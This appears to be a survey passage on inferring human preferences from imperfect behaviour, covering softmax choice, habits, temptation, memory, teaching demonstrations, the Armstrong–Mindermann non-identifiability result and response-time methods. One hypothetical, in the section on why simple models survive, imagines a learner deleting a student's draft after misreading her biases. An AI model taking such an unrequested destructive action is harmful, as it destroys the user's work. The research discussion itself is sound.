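Sharpening and majority votes remove a mistake only if other people, or the same person on other days, usually don't make it. Many researchers think most human mistakes don't meet this condition. People forget things, give in to temptation and keep up bad habits, and a learner could in principle predict when they will. If it instead treats these mistakes as random noise and they don't average out, it infers that the person wanted the result.

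### Do people choose like soft maximisers?

The twin-roads problem is better known in a version about buses. A commuter likes her car and the red bus equally, so she takes each half the time. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, a soft maximiser drives only a third of the time. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and take each colour of bus a quarter of the time.

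A learner that watches the real commuter and inverts the softmax formula gets her preferences wrong. She takes the car twice as often as either bus, so with β = 2 the learner infers that she values it (log 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 more than either bus. If the buses came in ten colours, the inferred gap would grow to 1.15, although she still doesn't care whether she drives. Economists often fix this by modelling her as choosing between car and bus first and then picking a colour, but the modeller has to decide which options belong together.

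Context effects are harder to fix. Under the softmax formula, a new option can only lower the shares of the existing ones, because it adds a term to the denominator. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that a new option can also raise a share. Suppose a driver is torn between a fast toll road and a slow free one, and a second toll road opens that is just as fast but costs more. Hardly anyone takes it, but the original toll road now looks like a bargain and may attract more drivers than before. No model that adds random errors to fixed values can produce this, whatever the errors look like, because an extra competitor can't turn a losing option into the winner. (Later work by Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect often disappears when people see or taste the options and don't just read numbers about them, so it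 may matter less in everyday life.)

Repeated mistakes are probably the biggest problem for a learner. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with three routes to work, worth 4, 5 and 1. With β = 1, a soft maximiser takes the best route 72% of the time and the second-best 27% of the time. Suppose she takes the second-best route four days in a row, which has about a one in 200 chance of happening. A learner that knows the rewards and uses the formula still predicts a 72% chance that she will take the best route on the fifth day, because the formula treats each day as independent. A learner that doesn't know the rewards would infer that she prefers the second-best route.

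Laidlaw and Dragan also tested the formula on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the softmax model predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing. A softmax model worked much better for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Experienced drivers may be closer to soft maximisers than people playing a video game are. The comparison also favours the taxi model, because Ziebart and colleagues had fitted its rewards to the drivers' own behaviour, whereas the Overcooked model assumed that players cared only about the game's score.

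### Habits and routines

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is that a person chooses a whole policy and then sticks to it. The probability of each policy $\pi$ depends on its expected return $J(\pi)$:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

This still favours good behaviour, but one action is now evidence about the next. Suppose, in a simplified version of the commuter example, that she has one of three habits, each of which means taking a favourite route 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. With β = 1, the learner initially gives a probability of 29% to the habit of favouring the second-best route, so it predicts a 30% chance that she will take that route on the first day. After it sees her do so once, the probability of that habit rises to 88%, and the predicted chance that she will take the same route the next day rises to 80%.

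In a real environment there are far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy, so that different vectors produce different habits, such as walking around an obstacle to the left or to the right. In Overcooked, their model predicted real players almost as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games in the same kitchen. Their model needed no human data beforehand and adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes. Helpers trained to work with this model also scored higher with a simulated human partner than helpers trained to work with a soft maximiser. But remembering the partner's earlier moves made little difference to the helpers' scores.

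The model received the true reward in all these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring rewards to future work. They argue that if the softmax model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the reward from behaviour. This claim is too strong, because a learner can mispredict most individual moves and still identify the goal.

Wikispeedia is a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan used a player's first few clicks to guess which of two equally distant pages was the target. A plain softmax model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 66% when they assumed that players also have routines for reaching about 150 well-connected pages, such as "United States" or "Europe". In the best-fitting version, players followed a routine with β = 3.0 but otherwise chose with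 β = 0.4.

Someone may always cross the city by taxi because she has never considered borrowing a friend's bicycle, but a learner that ignores routines might infer that she enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan tested this on a simulated taxi driver whose routines took her slightly out of her way. After five trips, a model that allowed for routines, without knowing which ones she had, gave her true reward function a probability of 55%, compared with less than 3% for a model that ignored routines. In a related test in which the routines were known, the model that ignored them gave the true reward function less and less probability as it observed more trips.

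The two β values in Wikispeedia suggest a more general model in which a person is more careful or skilled in some states than in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) gives each state its own rationality level $\beta(s)$, so that the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{\sum_s \beta(s)\,r(s)}$. Only the product of $\beta(s)$ and the reward $r(s)$ affects behaviour, so a careless person who values a state highly can look the same as a careful person who values it only a little. Lerner proposes to separate the two by watching several people who share a goal but differ in skill. This requires some restriction on how β can vary, because doubling the reward in one state and halving everyone's β there would leave behaviour unchanged. Lerner recovered the right values in a toy example but did not run the planned experiments on human data.

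### Temptation and false beliefs

Most people offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31 days choose to wait for the \$110, but some of them take the \$100 when the day comes. Someone who discounts by a fixed factor per day would never change her mind like this. *Hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by $1 + k \times \text{delay}$, can explain the change. A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 0.2$ per day values the two amounts at 14.3 and 15.3 today, so she plans to wait. Thirty days later she values them at 100 and 91.7, so she takes the \$100.

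Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built planners of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). A *naive* planner doesn't expect to be tempted. She sets off for a healthy restaurant, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A *sophisticated* planner knows her weakness and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A softmax learner would have difficulty accounting for the detour, but a learner that allows for temptation can infer that she likes doughnuts and would rather not eat them. A planner can also be unaware that a restaurant has closed. In the paper's experiment, people asked to explain the same choices also pointed to temptation and false beliefs.

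False beliefs can also concern how the world works. A driver who skids on ice probably didn't want to skid, but her steering may make perfect sense for a dry road. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), therefore assume that a person plans well in the world she imagines. They use the soft Bellman equations of maximum causal entropy but replace the real probabilities of the next state with the person's own beliefs $\hat T$:

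$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')\right]$$

The learner first estimates $\hat T$ from tasks where her goal is known, then uses it to infer her reward in new tasks. It needs several known tasks because, with only one, it could explain all her actions with a $\hat T$ in which each one takes her straight to the goal. In a simulated grid world, this method recovered rewards that ordinary IRL got wrong. Learning her beliefs and rewards together worked much worse.

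Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game than for the real one. For each button press, a program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

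The program clearly helped the players, but this doesn't prove that they had false beliefs. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as though it ran at a lower speed, and the program might help her as well. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but find it too hard to plan with.

### Bad memory

A person who keeps looking for her phone in the wrong places may be searching sensibly, given what she remembers. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models someone who forgets some past observations and forms beliefs from the rest. This person is more likely, but not certain, to choose the actions that look better given those beliefs.

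Their test is a T-shaped maze. The walker has to look at an object in a room at the bottom and then go to the end of the maze that has the same object. At every step, she forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ. With perfect memory, she looks once and walks straight to the correct end. At θ = 0.4 she looks several times before setting off, and at θ = 0.7 she sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. With no memory at all, she guesses without looking. The extra looks are a good way to cope with a bad memory, but a learner that assumed random noise might take them for mistakes.

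Zhu and colleagues' algorithm estimates θ as the walker acts. It tracks many guesses about θ and, for each one, many versions of what she might still remember. It gives more weight to those that make her latest action likely. After 100 steps, its average error was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that left people alone if they had good memories, mostly reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful where to go.

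This was a fairly easy test. All the walkers were simulated, and the learner was given the maze, the goal and the exact rule for how they forgot, so it had to estimate only one number. Real people forget in more complicated ways.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a general framework for such models, which separates how a person forms beliefs from how she acts on them. The analyst specifies some parts of the model in advance and learns the rest from behaviour. For example, someone studying doctors could specify their goals and learn how optimistic each doctor's beliefs are.

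### Detours that are meant to teach

Some apparent mistakes are deliberate. A cook who is teaching a beginner may wash her hands for much longer than necessary, so that the beginner notices. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, model a demonstrator who chooses a path by how well it would teach an observer her reward function:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(\text{path} \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid \text{path})^{\alpha}$$

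The observer in this formula does ordinary Bayesian IRL and assumes the demonstrator is a soft maximiser. The number α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative paths.

In one experiment, people walked across a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. The model predicted a difference between the groups for two of the goals. For those goals, the people who were showing took the more revealing route on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for the others.

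In a second experiment, people lost points for stepping on tiles of some colours but not others. People demonstrating this went out of their way to walk on the safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times for people only doing the task. A softmax model fitted the demonstrations worse than the teaching model, even when Ho and colleagues allowed it more noise.

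A standard IRL algorithm still learned the rewards better from these odd paths than from efficient ones. Its model of the demonstrators' behaviour was wrong, but they had chosen paths that would be informative to an observer with that model. It probably also helped that Ho and colleagues didn't let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Otherwise it might have inferred that the coloured tiles people looped between were rewarding.

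### When a known bias helps the learner

The noise of a soft maximiser can reveal more about rewards than perfect choice does, and the same is true of many systematic errors. Chan and colleagues represent each bias as a change to the Bellman equation:

| Bias | What changes in the person's planning |
|---|---|
| Optimism | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are, and bad ones less likely |
| Illusion of control | She raises each outcome's probability to a power $n$ and rescales, so a high $n$ makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
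| Short-sightedness | She discounts the future too steeply or looks only a few steps ahead |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains, and large amounts count for less than they should |
| Neglect of duration | She cares about the best moment and not the total |

In their random environments, every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that gave the learner more information than perfect behaviour did. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by the "illusion of control" with $n = 0.1$. This setting is the opposite of an illusion of control, because the person thinks all possible outcomes are almost equally likely.

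These biases help the learner when they make behaviour depend more on what the person wants. On an icy grid with a hole and two prizes, a rational walker in some places steps away from the hole whichever prize is larger. An optimist in the same place heads for the larger prize, so the learner can infer which prize that is.

Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulation with four equally likely reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the learner still gave the true one a probability of about 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, which typically raised that probability to 50%. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could train to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task, though doing this in a real car seems unsafe.

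A learner benefits from a person's bias only if its model of the person includes that bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed a soft maximiser with β = 10, it sometimes ended up with worse beliefs than it started with. For example, a short-sighted walker may go to a small prize because she never noticed a larger one farther away, and the learner concludes that the two are worth about the same to her. Assuming the wrong model did much more harm than the biases themselves. A β of 10 may have made this worse, since it leads the learner to treat every action as strong evidence of what the person values.

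However, the learner's model didn't have to be perfect. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked better than softmax. So did a model that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, such as discounting too steeply and looking only a few steps ahead.

### What language models expect of people

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared language models' predictions and simulations of people's choices with a large dataset of human decisions. They tested several models that were advanced at the time, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. Both the predicted and the simulated choices were more rational than the ones people made. Designers therefore may not be able to rely on a language model to predict which mistakes people make, even though it was trained on a great deal of text about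 human behaviour.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people expect others to act rather than how people actually act. A learner that relies on such a model to interpret someone's choices will tend to mistake her errors for preferences, much as another person might.

Newer models may be better at predicting human mistakes, but their own answers aren't enough to show whether they are. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but the most advanced ones often answered questions about beliefs rationally. A model that reasons correctly about probabilities could still wrongly predict that people will too.

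### Why simple models survive

Defenders of the softmax model reply that a detailed model can be wrong in more harmful ways than a simple one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that models human error as hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

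Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the person's *planner*, the procedure that turns an environment and a reward function into a policy, and then looked for the rewards that would make this planner behave as the person did. Behaviour alone can't determine both the planner and the rewards, so they tried two ways of adding information. In the first, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 tasks and had it infer the rewards for another 1,000. In the second, they gave it no rewards, but started the network as a nearly optimal planner. Without this starting point, the second version earned almost no reward.

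The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal, and the others were naive or sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each also had a version with softmax noise. The table shows the share of the available reward that a perfect planner earned by following the inferred rewards, averaged over the six demonstrators in each group.

| Learner's model of the person | Without softmax noise | With softmax noise | All |
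|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, fixed | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to plan like a soft maximiser | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network fitted to the person, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network fitted to the person, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |

For demonstrators without noise, the fixed exact planner did best by a clear margin, even though its model of the demonstrator was wrong for five of the six. With the naive demonstrator, for example, it earned 96%, compared with 91% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners reduced performance by more than learning the biases improved it.

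The simple model did worse with noisy demonstrators. The exact planner earned only 9% with the ordinary soft maximiser and 48% with the noisy naive demonstrator, while the network with known rewards earned 91% and 98%. The exact planner's scores closely follow those of the network trained to plan optimally, so it was probably built to allow for far fewer mistakes than these demonstrators made. A fixed model that does well despite assuming the wrong bias can therefore still fail badly if it assumes the wrong amount of noise.

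The test was also easy in one respect, because a learner could earn nearly all the reward by finding the best square and staying there, without understanding a demonstrator who reached it by a strange route. But the networks planned with only ten rounds of updates, so they probably couldn't take account of prizes on the far side of the grid. Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to make their approach more practical, but the best-performing version would still need thousands of tasks in which someone already knows what the person wants.

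## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from rationality

Shah and colleagues could learn a person's biases and rewards together only by using known rewards from other tasks or by assuming at the start that the person was nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that every learner needs some information or assumption of this kind. A person's behaviour depends on her values and on how she turns them into actions, and a learner that knows neither can explain any behaviour with any values.

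### Three explanations of one driver

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns reward functions into policies, so it contains all her skill and biases. Together, $p$ and $R$ explain her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof, which they call trivial, uses the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

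The driver with $\beta = 2$ takes her three roads on 51%, 42% and 7% of trips. Here are three explanations that fit her equally well:

| Driver | What the roads are worth to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0.9 and 0 | Softmax with β = 2 |
| Perverse | −1, −0.9 and 0 | Softmax with β = −2, which favours worse roads |
| Habitual | 0, 0 and 0 | Fixed percentages, whatever the roads are worth |

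The perverse driver wants the opposite of what the sensible driver wants and is bad at getting it. Her exponentials are $e^{(-2)(-1)} = 7.39$, $e^{(-2)(-0.9)} = 6.05$ and 1, the same as before. The habitual driver has no preferences.

Watching the driver in more places doesn't help, because the perverse driver acts the same as the sensible one everywhere. For their behaviour to match in problems with several steps, the perverse driver must also plan perversely. The equations of the maximum-causal-entropy model imply this, because reversing the signs of $\beta$ and $R$ also reverses the signs of $Q_{\text{soft}}$ and $V_{\text{soft}}$, so $\beta Q_{\text{soft}}$, which determines her choices, stays the same in every state of every environment.

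A learner that knows the person is rational can do much better. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a learner that can change the environment the person acts in. They prove that if she always responds optimally and the learner can arrange the environment however it likes, her behaviour in a single well-chosen environment determines the reward of every state, up to an added constant and a positive multiple. (A constant reward also fits, as it always does.)

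Potential shaping, the harmless ambiguity from earlier, never changes which of two policies is better, but confusing the sensible driver with the perverse one reverses every comparison. If the learner takes the best road, it loses nothing if she is sensible and 1 if she is perverse. For the middle road the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, and for the bad road they are 1 and 0. The two losses always add to 1, so whatever the learner does, it loses at least half the maximum in one of the two cases. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017 for learners whose reward signal is corrupted, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to learning from people.

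### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

Many hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't eliminate the perverse and habitual drivers, even though they seem contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

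For the habitual driver, the proof has two steps:

1. Any explanation of her behaviour becomes a program for the behaviour itself if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour.
2. That shortest program becomes the habitual explanation if we add an instruction to ignore the reward and then set the reward to zero. The habitual explanation is therefore only slightly longer than the program.

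Suppose the shortest program for everything she would ever do is 1,000,000 bits long, and each addition takes 100 bits. Every explanation then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the habitual one needs at most 1,000,100, so it is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest possible explanation.

The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two are almost the same length. A small difference can still matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If the minus signs took 10 bits, the sensible explanation would be about a thousand times as probable. But this advantage would depend on the programming language. The perverse explanation might be shorter in a language whose basic search routine finds the smallest number instead of the largest.

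Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept as right is considerably more complex than the habitual one. They argue that a realistic planner has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In anchoring experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

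A program for her behaviour already includes such facts, but Armstrong and Mindermann think that sorting them into wants and mistakes takes further information, because people sort them differently. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is suggestive but hardly proves the conjecture. The main result doesn't need it, because even if the right explanation were as short as the habitual one, we couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

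Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't help, because the habitual planner takes no longer to run than the behaviour it reproduces. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't help either, since a reward that is always zero is as simple as possible. And if only the planner has to be simple, the learner can suppose that the advisor perfectly maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does. Picking a programming language in which the right explanation is just the character "0" would require already knowing that explanation.

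A learner might do better by looking at how a person reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both reward functions, although they are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

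### Christiano's argument about unlimited data

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real learners have far less data and computing power, but he still considers it wide open.

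Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. Here the predictions are already perfect, so a machine that acts on them will do exactly what the person would have done, including her mistakes. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour to leave out, and predictive accuracy doesn't help with that. So the model of her errors is, in Christiano's words, "the main affair", and he doubts that it is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

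Sharpening a copy of someone's choices doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that her rare choices are mistakes. If she were the perverse driver, sharpening would make the copy worse by her own standards.

Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem either. The table already includes her answers, along with everything else she would do, and they are evidence about her values only if the learner assumes that she mostly knows what she wants and says so. That assumption is reasonable, but the learner can't get it from the table.

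Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. Such a model may be enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Skalse and Abate similarly expect nobody will ever eliminate misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains. Christiano also considers it possible that the question has no good answer. If someone asked what the human brain is optimising, the most principled reply might be reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

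### What choices reveal about β

Most researchers rule out the perverse and habitual drivers by assuming softmax choice with a positive β. A smaller version of the problem remains if the learner doesn't know β, because choices reveal only the product of β and the gaps in value. Our driver could have $\beta = 2$ and roads worth 1, 0.9 and 0, or $\beta = 20$ and roads worth 0.1, 0.09 and 0. Both give the same choice probabilities, so the learner can't tell how careful the driver is or how much the driver cares about the choice, however many trips it sees. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, find the same ambiguity in competitive games between two soft maximisers.

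Doubling every value and halving β doesn't change which policy is best or how the others rank, so for many purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. The scale matters when the learner has to compare the advisor's values with something else, such as how much of another person's money to spend on getting her home sooner. It also matters if β differs between situations, as in Lerner's model, because the learner may then misjudge which situations she cares about most.

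Virk and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the reward function in advance. The learner can then recover both the rewards and β, as long as the players don't choose completely at random and their behaviour is varied enough to distinguish the features of the game. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimates of $1/\beta$ and the rewards are wrong by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features is still right. Fixing the size is a choice of units, so the learner needs more evidence or further assumptions to tell whether one person cares more than another.

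### Tasks with known rewards

One option is to watch the person pursue a goal that the learner already knows. For example, the learner could pick two roads that the driver likes equally and pay her £1 each time she takes the first. If she takes it 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, so her β is 2 per pound. If her unpaid choices between two other roads later have log-odds of 0.2, the learner can infer that she values the difference at about 10p.

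*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests this idea. The learner observes a person giving feedback five times for each of four known reward functions, fits β to that feedback, and then uses it to infer an unknown reward function. With simulated soft maximisers, it did about as well as a learner given the true β.

In a study with seven people, the controls for giving demonstrations were slippery and hard to use, while comparing two paths was easy. Fitting $\beta$ instead of assuming $\beta = 1$ improved the inferences from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

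The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal in the same way as their own. The paper compares this to being able to "incept" a reward function into someone's head. A driver might concentrate harder when someone is paying her, or she might not take a game with artificial points very seriously. In either case, the fitted β would be wrong for her everyday choices.

A fitted β also has to carry over from one goal to another. In simulations, it carried over well for short-sighted people but much less well for optimists, whose best-fitting β varied with the reward function. For optimists, the fitted β was no better than the default.

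### Several people who want the same thing

Suppose a second driver takes the same three roads on 59%, 40% and 1% of her trips. The log-odds between the best road and the worst are about 4 for her and 2 for the first driver. If the two have the same values, the second driver must have twice the β. The learner still can't tell whether their β levels are 2 and 4 or 1 and 2, but it can infer that the second driver's choices deserve more weight. If their values differ, the second driver may be no more rational than the first and may just care more about saving time.

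*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) allows demonstrators' values to differ somewhat. Each demonstrator $i$ has her own rationality level $\beta_i$ and acts on a distorted version $R + \epsilon_i$ of a shared reward function $R$. The learner estimates all of these together by maximising the likelihood of the observed behaviour.

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward function isn't the only solution. The learner could set the shared reward to zero and explain each person's behaviour entirely by her own distortion. They discourage this with a penalty on large distortions, which amounts to assuming that people's goals are mostly alike. If everyone has the same bias, the learner will attribute it to the shared reward.

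In a simulated grid world with five demonstrators, the method's policies scored 30% higher on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all the demonstrators as one person. In the game Lunar Lander, with simulated demonstrators who were both noisy and biased, the method scored 28% higher than the best demonstrator, while a standard method scored 32% lower than that demonstrator. The learner found good policies, but it could have done so without correctly separating β, the shared reward and the distortions. Outside the grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani didn't check the learned rewards themselves.

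### A prior over β

A Bayesian learner can treat β as one more unknown. Kleine Büning and colleagues compute a joint posterior over rewards and β, starting from an exponential prior on β, which favours low values. They consider only rewards that are at least 0 in every state and add up to 1.

The experiment used a maze where the learner unlocked doors and its partner, who knew where the prizes were, moved a cart. The partner was a soft maximiser with $\beta = 10$, which the learner didn't know. The learner's regret fell as it watched more episodes, and it learned much more when it could vary the maze than when it watched the partner in the same maze every time.

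Restricting the rewards in this way still doesn't completely fix their scale. Suppose the person chooses between three places. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 with $\beta = 2$ give the same choices as rewards of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 with $\beta = 4$, since the gap has halved and $\beta$ has doubled. Both sets of rewards add up to 1. Data can't change the relative probability of these two explanations, which depends entirely on the learner's prior. More generally, a Bayesian learner with more data can estimate the product of $\beta$ and the reward gaps more precisely, but it still relies on its prior to divide that product between them.

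### How long she takes to decide

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often explain this with the *drift–diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates evidence until it favours one option by enough. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the gap in value $u$, but random noise pushes it up and down along the way. She decides when the total reaches $a$ in one direction or the other, so a high $a$ means that she is cautious. The model gives

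$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{decision time}] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The first formula is softmax choice with $\beta = 2a$. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) both point out that a researcher who ignores response times is left with the ordinary model of noisy choice.

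A learner can work out both $u$ and $a$ if it observes how long each choice took as well as the choice itself. The choices alone give only the product $au$. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) shows that if we score each choice as 1 for one option and −1 for the other, the average score divided by the average time is $u/a$. Multiplying the two results gives $u^2$, and dividing $au$ by $u/a$ gives $a^2$.

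For example, suppose two people each pick the better option 88% of the time, so $au = 1$ for both. The first takes 0.76 seconds on average, which gives $a = 1$ and $u = 1$. The second takes 3.05 seconds, which gives $a = 2$ and $u = 0.5$, so the second person is twice as cautious but cares half as much.

Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. If someone in an online shop skips nearly every product, we can learn little from her choices about which ones she dislikes most, but she will probably skip those fastest.

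This solves the problem only if the noise has the same known size for everyone, as the formulas assume. If one person's noise, caution and value gaps are all twice as large as another's, the two make the same choices and take the same time over them. So the learner can separate caution from everything else, but it can't tell someone who cares more from someone who perceives the difference more clearly.

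Real response times also depend on how fast a person reads and how complicated the question is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as answers by the same person, and uses only their order. In tests with simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as the standard Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. Comparing times within groups makes the method more robust, but it loses the comparison between people because it ignores each person's overall speed.

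### Is it enough to assume that people are better than random?

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they didn't get from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

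A very modest one is that people do better than random at whatever they are doing. The table applies it to the driver who takes the three roads on 51%, 42% and 7% of trips:

| Explanation | Value of the roads | Her average | Average of random choice | Better than random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, β = 2 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.89 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Sensible, β = 20 | 0.1, 0.09, 0 | 0.089 | 0.063 | Yes |
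| Perverse, β = −2 | −1, −0.9, 0 | −0.89 | −0.63 | No |
| Habitual, no values | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Habitual, likes only the middle road | 0, 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.33 | Yes |

The assumption rules out the perverse driver, the most dangerous of the three because a learner that wrongly took the driver to be perverse would do the opposite of what she wants. More generally, for any reward function $R$, behaviour that beats random choice under $R$ does worse than random under $-R$, so the assumption allows at most one of the two.

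The assumption also rules out the habitual driver with no values, but only narrowly, because she does exactly as well as random choice. It doesn't rule out a driver whose habit happens to serve her values. To exclude her, the learner needs the stronger assumption that the driver would do better than random whatever she wanted. A fixed habit can't satisfy this, because a habit that serves one set of values works against the opposite set.

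If she were paid to take different roads and took them, that would be some evidence for the stronger assumption. But a determined sceptic could describe taking whichever road pays as just another habit. No experiment can refute the sceptic, though few people would find that description convincing.

Neither assumption narrows down the size of β, since every positive β beats random choice, and neither identifies which of her regular choices are mistakes. The learner could still suppose that she always wants to do exactly what she does, in which case none of her choices are mistakes. Assuming softmax choice rules out many more possibilities, but it is a much stronger assumption about people.

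Even the modest assumption that a person chooses better than random is sometimes false. The driver whose faulty satnav sends her down the bad road on 60% of trips averages 0.39, while choosing roads at random would average 0.63. A learner that made this assumption about her would reject her real values and accept their exact opposite.

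## The view that mistakes should be bounded, not modelled

Instead of assuming that the satnav driver beats random choice, a learner can assume only that she loses at most some amount ε compared with the best she could have done. This needs no β and no formula for how she chooses, so it covers slips, habits, temptation and faulty satnavs alike. The learner keeps every reward function that is consistent with the limit. (This ε is unrelated to the one in Kosoy's ε-sane advisor.)

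### Feasible reward sets

The *feasible reward set* is the set of reward functions that fit someone's behaviour. In the original version, the demonstrator is assumed to be perfect, and the set contains every reward function that makes her policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several imperfect demonstrators, each with her own limit on how far her policy can fall short of optimal. The set then contains only reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within her limit.

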